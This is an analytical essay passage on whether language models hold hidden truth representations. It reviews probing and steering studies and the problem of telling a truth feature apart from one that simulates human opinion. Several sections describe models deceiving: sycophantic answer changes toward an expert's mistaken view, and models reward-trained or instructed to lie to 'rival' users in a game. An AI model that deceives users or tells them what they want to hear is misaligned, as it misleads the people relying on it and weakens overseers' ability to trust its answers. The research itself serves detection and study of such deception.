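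To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes an idealised ablation. It reduces the information an activation carries about that property, as measured by every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read it, and leaves information about other properties intact. The model uses the information if its output then gets worse at the task "in an expected way". This phrase excludes cases where the information has some other causal role. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using the fact that "man" is singular. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but the change is no evidence that it was using grammatical number.

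Herrmann and Levinstein are interested in belief rather than grammar, and they set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the beliefs that researchers decode should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: they should be logically consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
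- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: when the model computes its next-word probabilities or generates text, the representation should generally serve "in a role appropriate for belief".

Neither definition of use mentions how the model answers when asked whether a statement is true. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use, even though nobody asked it whether umbrellas keep people dry. In another example, pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity leads the model to recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one because it is "cheaper".

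Both definitions require an effect on some output. Harding's task can be anything for which we can rate outputs as better or worse, and a language model's outputs are probabilities for the next token. She allows for internal effects in two places. Later layers may compensate for an early intervention or amplify it into strange behaviour, so she suggests measuring its effect on the prediction already readable from the next layer. She also notes that an explanation of a model can predict how an intervention should change what probes read at later layers. But she offers this as a way to test explanations, and her definition of use still refers to outputs.

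In the worked model, the test results depend heavily on the task. If the task is to answer as people would, ablating the truth feature in version A changes no answers, so the model does not use that feature for the task. If the task is instead to answer truthfully, and people are right about most of the questions, the human-simulation feature can be mistaken for a representation of truth. It carries information about truth, and ablating it makes the answers worse. On the goldfish question, switching it from "false" to "true" improves the answer, which is how Harding tests for misrepresentation.

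As a safeguard, Harding requires an intervention on truth to leave other information unchanged, including information about what people would say. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. The remedy she mentions is to run the experiment only on inputs where the properties differ. For truth and the human view, those inputs are the disagreement cases.

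Herrmann and Levinstein's standards have a similar weakness. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that many other properties coincide with truth on those facts, including "being true and believed by most Westerners". They also list being believed by most Westerners among the structures that satisfy coherence. A human-simulation feature could therefore do well on accuracy, coherence and perhaps uniformity. If researchers measured use only by true-or-false answers, the human-simulation feature could meet all four requirements in a human-simulating model, while the truth feature would fail on use.

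### A person who always says what others expect

Suppose Ana's manager is proud of the office lift, so Ana tells anyone who asks that it is safe. But she believes the cable is badly worn, so she takes the stairs, leaves early for meetings on the ninth floor and expects the lift to be out of order by winter. If a private inspection report changed her mind, she would start using the lift but still give the same answer. If the manager said the lift was dangerous, her answer would change.

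An experimenter who recorded only Ana's answers would conclude that her opinion of the cable has no effect and that she believes whatever her manager believes. Her real belief shows in what she does and in what she infers from it. This fits the definition of belief that Hase and colleagues adopt from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, in which a belief is an informational state, separate from any motive, that can combine with motives and with other information. Ana's belief about the cable combines with her wish to arrive on time and makes her leave early. What she says depends on a different motive, her wish to please her manager.

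The output-based test can find the truth feature of a model that lies by inverting the truth. If Ana always said the opposite of what she believed, changing her mind would still change her answers. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that having more true beliefs would help a model that is trying to deceive, just as it would help an honest one. The test misses the truth feature only if the model's answers don't depend on it, as Ana's actual answers don't depend on her beliefs.

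Philosophers would say that Ana asserts something she does not believe. People who assert a claim present themselves as believing it or having grounds for it. This is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. People who only read a sentence aloud don't present themselves this way. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether twelve language models are sensitive to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud. In the test scenario, a speaker named Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version she states this sincerely. In another, a teacher has asked her to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment of her own.

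With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin was reading. The same change of scene raised acceptance of an ordinary, coherent sentence by only 6 points. Without reasoning, the increases were 40 and 15 points. The models' judgements therefore depend on whether a speaker asserts or recites a sentence, though their reasoning traces suggest that they were recalling a rule about the paradox rather than working out Robin's state of mind. The experiment tested how models judge somebody else's words, not whether their own answers are assertions. A model that has learned to give acceptable answers may be closer to reciting them, as Robin does with her worksheet.

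Even a sincere speaker's assertions can differ from her beliefs. Zheng and colleagues describe someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times. She says, with good grounds, that the glass is safe, but she steps back because she still expects it to give way.

### Two views of an unused truth feature

On a strict view, a truth feature that has no effect on the model's answers is not a belief. A broader view rejects this as confusing assertion with belief, because a belief may affect something other than the model's answers.

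The strict view is more plausible for language models than for people. We can watch Ana take the stairs, but a language model does little except produce text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that changing the context to see how the text changes is an unreliable way to establish belief, because the change may alter what the model believes, start it role-playing or give it a reason to mislead. Direct answers at least give researchers something definite to measure.

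However, under the strict view, a model by definition cannot be dishonest in Ana's way. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world and call the agent honest if its answers accurately report them. This definition only works if we can identify the beliefs separately from the answers. If only states that affect the answers can be beliefs, a model that has completely replaced the truth with the human view has no contrary belief to conceal. The strict view would then imply that there is no latent knowledge to elicit in the most serious cases, even though the diamond would still be missing.

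The two views disagree most clearly about a model whose truth feature helps it predict text but not answer questions. Suppose such a model denies, when asked, that goldfish can remember things for months. It then reads a story in which a keeper trains a goldfish to push a lever in March and returns it to the same tank in June. The model predicts that the fish will push the lever, and flipping its truth feature makes it predict that the fish will ignore the lever. On the strict view the model doesn't believe that goldfish have long memories, but on the broad view it may well, since the feature guides its predictions as a belief would. By Harding's criteria, the model could represent the truth relative to the task of continuing stories but not relative to that of answering questions. Herrmann and Levinstein would count the story as at least some evidence that the model uses the feature, because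 the feature helps determine the output distribution.

Hofweber and colleagues would object to the broad view for a different reason. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining something false. They argue that during pre-training, a model's internal states are defective only if they contribute to bad predictions of text. An inaccurate picture of the world would not be defective if it led to better predictions. So a state that helps a purely pre-trained model continue stories can represent the world without being a belief.

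Herrmann and Levinstein's partial reply is that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people still came to track the truth. But Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a model tracks the truth, because they deny only that truth is the standard by which its states succeed or fail. They add that fine-tuning can make truth the standard if it rewards truthful answers. In a human-simulating model, however, the raters rewarded answers they believed were true, and the human-simulation feature earned that reward. It is not obvious that such fine-tuning would turn the truth feature into a belief.

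On both the strict and broad views, a truth feature that affects no answer, other prediction or later computation is not a belief. Showing that a real model's truth feature has no effect would be difficult, because the researcher may have found only a leftover copy, like the late object counts in vision transformers. Even if intervening on that copy changes nothing, an earlier copy may still have shaped everything that followed.

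A feature that affects nothing could still be useful to the people running the SmartVault, who want to know where the diamond is, whether or not the feature counts as a belief. But they would have less reason to trust it. Training corrects a feature only through its effects on what the model gets right or wrong, so it would not keep an unused feature accurate.

### Whether "used somewhere" is too easy to satisfy

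The broad view needs some condition on use, but requiring only that the feature affect something somewhere in the network would exclude very little. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses a complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey that researchers call almost any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output a representation. Ramsey calls the result "an utterly vacuous outlook". In the worked model, even a push in a random direction moves the score slightly. If any effect counted, almost every direction would pass, and Roger's huge number of truth-like candidates would return.

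Yetman replies that a state needs more than an effect to count as a representation. A system's internal state represents a feature of the world if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it. If its owner could only use it to mop up spilled milk, the map would still have an effect, but one unrelated to the streets it shows. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the owner does with the map relates to ink.

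The behaviour need not be successful. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and the map still helps explain why. The same applies to a model that uses the truth to mislead. Yetman also thinks that Harding ties representation too closely to particular tasks. A map should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. On this approach, the goldfish story alone would be weak evidence. Flipping truth features should change predictions in the appropriate direction across many stories and subjects, and leave unrelated details, such as the colour of the tank, unchanged. A random direction might disturb all of these predictions but would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

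Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Harding likewise describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory, though she allows that practitioners could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. Both accounts therefore better support inferring that a representation exists from a suitable effect than inferring that none exists from a missing effect. The output-based test relies on the second inference when it rules out the truth feature.

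Another sign of belief is that changing one belief changes those that follow from it. A model that comes to accept that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that it has a brain, but its view on whether vipers are venomous should stay the same. In 2021, Hase and colleagues found that small models, with about 100 million parameters, showed such qualities only to a limited extent. The models gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions less than 70% of the time, and many of the dependencies between their beliefs made no sense. These tests also relied on stated answers, so a researcher studying a human-simulating model would have to look for the same pattern in its later internal inferences.

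The stronger condition is harder to test than the one it replaces. Herrmann and Levinstein compare belief with grammar, where the expected result is clear. If we edit the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has comprehensive tests of use across domains and tasks. Someone who holds the broad view therefore needs a specific hypothesis about where the model uses the truth feature, because otherwise no failed intervention could count against that view.

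## Truth directions that change answers when people and facts agree

Researchers have found many truth directions that pass the output-based test, which is the main reason to trust it. Nearly all of these directions come from statements that people and models both get right, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada". An honest model and a human-simulating one would give the same answers about such statements, so the value of these experiments depends on whether anything else in their design could distinguish the two.

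### How Marks and Tegmark made a model accept false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran the best known of these experiments in *The Geometry of Truth*, using LLaMA-2, a family of open models. They generated most of their statements from templates. One set contains statements about which country a city of more than 500,000 people is in, another contains translations of common Spanish words, and two compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other sets negate the city and Spanish statements with "not", or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

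Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might store the truth of a statement by patching activations between two prompts. Both prompts begin with two correctly labelled examples about cities. One then ends with "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and the other with "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researchers copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE.

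Three groups of activations had a large effect on the verdict. The group above the city's name probably encodes which city it is. The group at the end of the prompt is an answer feature. It encodes the verdict, since decoding it directly into words gives "true" or "TRUE". The third group lies above the statement's last word and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this group stores whether the statement is true, because of its position and its effect on the verdict, and they looked for truth directions there.

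This step already favours features that affect the model's answer. In a model like version A, patching an activation that carried only the truth feature would not have changed the answer, so the search would have missed it. Replacing Chicago with Toronto also changes both whether the statement is true and what people would say about it, so the patch can't show which of the two the model stores at the full stop.

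Marks and Tegmark then fitted directions to one dataset and steered with them on another. For instance, they tested a direction fitted to statements about cities on statements about Spanish words. They added the direction when the statement was false and subtracted it when it was true. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it once turned the average false statement into the average true one.

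Their effect measure starts from $PD$, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the averages for true and false statements in ordinary runs, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements after the push, the normalised indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Suppose the model averages +0.8 on true statements and −0.8 on false ones. A push that raises the false-statement average to +0.56 covers 1.36 of the 1.6 points between the two averages, for an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The effect in the other direction is measured the same way, by how far a push lowers the true-statement average toward −0.8.

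The table gives some of the effects on Spanish translations for two model sizes. The first number in each cell is for turning false statements true, and the second is for turning true statements false.

| Data used to fit the direction | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
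| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
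| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

These effects are large, and the transfer from cities to Spanish words shows that the city direction isn't specific to geography. But a human-simulation feature should transfer just as well. Burns expected models to have one because it helps on almost any topic.

### Why the difference between averages steers better

Difference in means is the subtraction of averages used in the worked model. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but difference in means had the larger effect in most comparisons, often by a wide margin on the smaller model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that the same gap had appeared earlier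 in inference-time intervention, a method that steers the outputs of selected attention heads.

Marks and Tegmark explain the gap geometrically. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and another feature, which varies independently of truth, along a direction that partly overlaps it. When true and false statements separate cleanly, logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest margin, so it tilts its direction away from the second feature, which would otherwise narrow the margin. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones cancels the second feature and leaves the truth direction. The best direction for sorting statements therefore need not be the one along which the model stores truth.

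This result has a less favorable interpretation in version C of the worked model, where the truth direction $u$ overlaps the human-view direction $v$, and $v$ alone determines the score. If all four combinations of truth and human view are equally common in the data, the difference between averages is $2u$, and adding it raises the score by 3. The widest-margin direction is the part of $u$ at right angles to $v$, because this removes all interference from the human view. Pushing along that direction does not change the score.

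Both directions classify truth perfectly in this example. Difference in means steers better only because its direction still overlaps the human view, which the model's answers always follow. A larger effect therefore isn't evidence that a method has isolated truth more cleanly. In Marks and Tegmark's data, the human view hardly ever varied independently of truth, so some other interfering feature must account for the gap they found between the methods.

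### Probable text and popular opinion

The datasets make it nearly impossible to distinguish the two views. Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that their models would almost certainly understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and any informed person would label these the same way. In the notation of the worked model, almost every statement has $t = h = +1$ or $t = h = -1$. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they use simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed".

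Most English speakers don't know what "silla" means, so the correct labels on the Spanish statements count against simulation of a person with no Spanish. But the model could equally well simulate somebody who knows the language, and the two labelled translations at the start of each steering prompt encourage it to do so.

Marks and Tegmark also tested on more varied statements from CommonClaim, a collection of sentences that GPT-3 generated and people labelled as true, false or neither. One claims that platypuses are not venomous, "contrary to popular belief", and is correctly labelled "false". Some of these sentences may well be cases where people and facts disagree. But the labels record human judgements, and Marks and Tegmark kept only sentences on which the labellers agreed. If all the labellers shared a misconception, a probe would have to repeat it to score well. They used the set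 to measure classification and did not steer on it.

"The Geometry of Truth" also controlled for confusing truth with text probability, which language models track and which is often higher for true sentences than for false ones. Truth correlated with LLaMA-2-70B's log probability at 0.85 for the plain city statements and 0.95 for the statements translating Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the most probable country under the model is France, which makes the sentence false.

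Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 passages of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes fitted to this set did well on the plain Spanish statements but worse than chance on some of the sets where probability and truth diverge. So the models linearly encode something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

Negation separates truth from the probability of a statement's wording, but not from human belief. A person who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false. Adding "not" therefore reverses both the truth of the statement and the human verdict, while the probability of the wording moves the other way. A human-simulation feature would pass this control as easily as a truth feature.

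The control also applies only to classification. The steering experiments used the plain Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. On the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from the likely and unlikely passages had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 (last row of the table). Marks and Tegmark suggest the correlation as a possible reason for the strength of this effect, but still list it as an open question. When two properties nearly coincide, a direction fitted to the wrong one can pass the output-based test, even though no true or false statements were used to fit it.

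Their work also offers a way to reduce this kind of confusion. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is reversed when the statements are negated, perhaps because the model represents how closely a city and a country are associated. Fitting one direction to both the plain and the negated sets reduces the influence of any feature that agrees with truth in one set and disagrees with it in the other. To apply this method to human belief, the second set would have to consist of cases where people's beliefs and the facts disagree.

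Such a correction can improve a probe's classification and still weaken its effect on answers. Adding negations to the city data raised the effects on the 13B model from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data made the probe more accurate on Spanish translations but reduced its effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark call this result surprising and do not explain it.

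The worked model's first prediction was that both the truth direction and the human-view direction pass the test on statements where people and facts agree. Marks and Tegmark's results are consistent with this for the truth direction, which would also pass in an honest model. Their paper did not fit a separate human-view direction, so the rest of the prediction remains untested here. The closest evidence comes from the likely-text direction, which shows that a close correlate of truth can pass on such statements.

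### General and specific truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, from February 2026, uses more varied data, including definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements and examples of several kinds of lying. It examines whether a model has one general truth direction or many specific ones. It reports both, along with directions that work for some kinds of statement but not others.

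The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the probe ranks false items above true ones more often than not. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted to any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets of lying. But a single probe fitted to all the data worked well on every dataset.

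To isolate the directions, the authors used a two-stage procedure:

1. They fitted a probe to all the datasets at once, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another to what remained. Repeating this gave several perpendicular directions that each worked across the datasets. They then removed directions that only some of the datasets shared.
2. They fitted new probes to each dataset separately. These mostly classified their own dataset well and did little better than chance on the others.

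The steering experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions with checked answers. For each question, the authors paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, so that a person's name competed with another person's name. They added a scaled truth direction to the output of one component of layer 15 and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect})$$

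The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. Because this effect is slightly larger, a researcher who checked only whether the outputs changed might accept the general direction along with the specific ones, even though it made the correct answer less likely.

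These effects are far smaller than Marks and Tegmark's, although the two scales are not directly comparable. The experiment also compares steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with random pushes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of a 5% change in the odds is specific to truth. The steering mostly strengthened answers the model already preferred. The specific directions added about 0.10 on questions where the model was most confident in the correct answer, but did almost nothing where it initially favoured the wrong one. The paper describes the effects as modest changes in confidence that do not reliably flip answers.

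They suggest that the general direction failed because it mixes factual truth with features of sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a user's opinion. The direction specific to sycophancy made the answers even worse, which supports this explanation. It also fits better than an explanation we might draw from the worked model, that fitting to many datasets removed the human view from the general direction and with it the influence on answers. A truth direction with no human-view component should have no effect on answers, but this one had a negative effect.

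### Whether the lying datasets contain disagreement cases

The statements in the main datasets do not help separate truth from human belief. Gemini-3-Pro, a model from Google, wrote the empirical set under instructions to give "basic, widely-known facts" and keep the claims "simple and uncontroversial". Those instructions exclude nearly every case where human belief differs from the facts.

In the sycophancy data, a model first answers a multiple-choice science question. It is then asked again, this time with a short biography of an expert, such as a professor of physics at Stanford, who says which answer they believe. In 8.5% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to match the expert's. The dataset pairs each case where the answer changed with one in which the expert gives the model's original answer, so the expert's opinion provides no reason to change it.

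In both halves of a pair, the model gives the answer that the user wants, but in only one half is it also the answer the model gave when nobody was trying to influence it. The results were much the same in a version restricted to questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In the lying half of each pair in that version, one named person, the expert, disagrees with the facts, and the model repeats the expert's mistake. A probe that detected only whether the user would accept the answer could not tell the halves apart, but probes fitted to these data could do so almost perfectly. However, they may have learned to detect a conflict between the model's first choice and the user's, which is a narrower property than truth.

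The other lying dataset reverses expectations instead of beliefs. The model receives the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or a false statement. A true statement counts as the lie, because the user expected a false one. The user may know which statements are true, so truth and human belief still agree, and only the requested output has changed. A probe fitted to this set scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

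One of the datasets does separate the truth from a person's stated view, but it was used to fit directions, not to steer. All the steering was done on SimpleQA Verified, where no user states an opinion and the wrong answer is taken from another question, so there is no reason to think people would prefer it. The small positive effects of the specific directions therefore only weakly support the first prediction, and the experiment again has no human-view direction to compare them with.

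The paper also finds that training changes the geometry. Probes fitted to ordinary statements, excluding ethical ones, detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models, which had learned only to predict text. The AUROC was lower, at 0.59 and 0.62, in the chat versions, which had been trained further. The paper suggests that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The change would be consistent with training that rewards answers people accept, but the comparison does not show that it made the models more sycophantic.

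### Directions chosen because they change the answer

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) builds the output-based test into its search for a "concept cone", the set of all directions formed by adding a few perpendicular vectors in non-negative amounts. The training objective rewards a vector when adding it makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements, when ablating it makes the model answer "No" to true statements, and when replies to unrelated instructions stay the same.

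The statements concern cities, chemical symbols and classes of animal, and the models answered nearly all of them correctly before any intervention. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from each cone, ablated them, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Ablation with a one-dimensional cone reversed 98.6% to 100% of the correct answers across five Qwen and Gemma models. The figure stayed at 100% in Qwen2.5-7B for cones of up to five dimensions, but fell to 27.1% at five dimensions in the small Gemma-2-2B.

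None of these statements is a disagreement case. High scores also mean less here than they would for a direction fitted to truth labels alone, because the search was for anything that turns "No" into "Yes" and back, which a truth feature, a human-simulation feature or an answer feature could all do. When Yu and colleagues let the model answer in any words, it sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. This shows that the vectors do more than promote one English token, but an answer feature would have the same effect.

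In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of between 0.12 and 0.23 with the difference-in-means direction, while every later vector had a cosine of around a billionth. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of about 1/60, so a value near a billionth looks like rounding error. This suggests that the procedure forced the later vectors to be perpendicular to the difference in means, which casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' interpretation that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth.

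If so, true and false statements have the same average component along each of those later vectors. A theorem Marks and Tegmark cite implies that no linear probe could then use that component to tell true statements from false ones. Yet Yu and colleagues report that these vectors also steer the answers. The vectors would then resemble the dormant direction in version C, which can change the output even though it carries no information about the statement.

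The type of ablation could help explain this. Yu and colleagues set a component to zero instead of to its average, so they also remove whatever part of it is common to all statements. If "Yes" answers depend on that common part, removing it could turn every "Yes" into "No" without erasing any information about truth. Their switching rate counts only true statements, so a model that answered "No" to everything after the ablation would score 100%. The directions in truth cones pass the test, which fits the first prediction, but it is doubtful that they are truth directions.

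### Certifying latent knowledge by its effect on the answer

The most direct use of such a test to certify hidden knowledge comes from Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*. Their method first uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between a question followed by its correct answer and the same question followed by a wrong one. Next, it pushes the model slightly forwards and backwards along each feature's direction $v$ and computes a causal knowledge score:

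$$\mathrm{CKS} = \frac{P(y^* \mid h + \epsilon v) - P(y^* \mid h - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ is a small number (0.1 in the experiments). A feature with a score above 0.15 counts as a "genuine knowledge feature". The final stage combines the features that pass, steers along the result and checks whether the model now gives the correct answer.

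Unlike the other experiments, this one includes many disagreement cases. TruthfulQA, one of its three benchmarks, has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. On these questions, Park and colleagues report success rates of 82.3% with Llama-3-8B and 86.7% with Llama-3-70B. Without the causal check, Llama-3-8B's rate falls to 76.1%.

These figures deserve little weight. The method needs the correct answer both to choose the features and to score them, so steering the model to that answer afterwards is a poor test of whether the model already knew it. The paper also reports an average of 84.7%, although the results in its table average 83.4%, and it credits contrast-consistent search to the wrong researchers.

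A more basic problem is that Park and colleagues don't compare a truth feature with a human-simulation feature, even on questions where the two would differ. On the goldfish question in version A, the truth feature would have a causal knowledge score of zero, while the human-simulation feature would have a positive score. The truth feature would therefore fail at any positive threshold, but at a low enough threshold the human-simulation feature would count as knowledge about goldfish, even in a network with no truth feature.

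## A game in which the better truth readout moved answers less

A fair trial of the output-based test would steer a model with two competing directions on questions where they disagree. The closest published experiment is a game in Dylan Jayabahu's September 2026 preprint, *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The model should give a false answer on half of the game's trials. Jayabahu fitted two directions to the same activations, one a far better readout of the truth than the other, and steered the model with each.

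### An ally, a rival and a letter code

Each trial opens with a system prompt that states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. Under the game's rules, the prescribed answer is the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival.

If the model replied with the digit itself, nobody could distinguish a feature for the prescribed answer from a feature for the output token. In the main version, the user therefore supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with a single letter. With the flag at 1, this code requires K for an ally and L for a rival. The letters and their order change on every trial, so a feature that stores "the answer is 1" does not correspond to any fixed letter.

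Some of the models learned the game from rewards. They earned +1 for telling an ally the truth and −1 for lying to one, and +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling one the truth. If allies and rivals are equally common, a model that always tells the truth averages −0.5, one that always lies averages +0.25, and one that follows the rules averages +1.25. Other models had no such training and received only a system prompt with instructions to lie to rivals.

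Of the four model families that Jayabahu trained on the letter code with these rewards, only Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers, learned to follow the rules. Qwen2.5-14B ended up lying to everyone. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. That answer was false about half the time, so their overall lying rates made it look as if they had partly learned to lie to rivals. With different rewards or training settings, Qwen and Llama also learned the rules.

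### Why ally trials cannot separate the bit from the prescribed answer

On ally trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted to these trials are therefore identical, because they are trained on the same labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial statements had nearly the same defect.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 0. As a truth probe, it has an AUROC of

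$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The rival trials with a true bit of 1 are the ones with a prescribed answer of 0. To evaluate the same scores against the prescribed answer, we exchange the two groups:

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1) = 1 - A_{\text{truth}}$$

The last step holds because one score must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other, so the three probabilities add up to one. Suppose two trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. Of the four possible pairs, only 0.6 and 0.5 have the higher score on the trial with a true bit of 1, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

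Jayabahu checked this relation at 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The relation follows from the labels, so the check confirms only that the code works. But the relation means that a truth probe that scores near zero on a lying model ranks the prescribed answers almost perfectly, and its low score is no evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

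A small change to the worked model shows how the reversal can happen. Let $t$ be +1 or −1 for the true bit and $p$ be +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer. Suppose the activation is $t\,u + c\,p\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and are at right angles, and $c$ is the strength of the prescribed answer relative to the bit. On ally trials $p = t$, so the difference between the averages is $2u + 2c\,v$. On rival trials $p = -t$, and a probe along this difference gives

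$$(2u + 2c\,v)\cdot(t\,u - c\,t\,v) = 2t\,(1 - c^2)$$

The probe ranks every rival trial correctly if $c$ is below 1 and in reverse if $c$ is above 1. It ranks ally trials perfectly either way. A probe could therefore work in the middle of a network and invert in later layers simply because those layers write the prescribed answer more strongly.

One of Jayabahu's comparisons shows how little a probe's performance on ally trials can reveal about its performance on rival trials. He gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to lie, in a version of the game where the model replies with the digit. For one wording, he compared a probe fitted to that wording's ally trials with a probe carried over from another wording. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the probe fitted to that wording had an AUROC of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had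 an AUROC of 0.986.

### Reading the bit in models that lie to rivals

Fitting a probe to ally and rival trials together separates the true bit from the prescribed answer, because all four combinations of the two are about equally common in the combined data. The same balance isolated $u$ in the worked model. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer, on rival trials not used to fit either probe.

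| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with changed settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with changed rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
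| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the reward-trained Gemma, the probe fitted on both contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. The ally-fitted probe read the bit correctly through layer 16, but its AUROC then fell sharply, to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 in one training run.

The rules also prescribe the opposite of the bit for the last two models' rivals, but these models did not follow the rules, and their probes fitted on allies did not invert. This suggests that inversion depends on the model computing the lie. However, when a model follows the rules without error, the prescribed answer always equals the model's own answer, so an inverted probe may be reading an answer feature.

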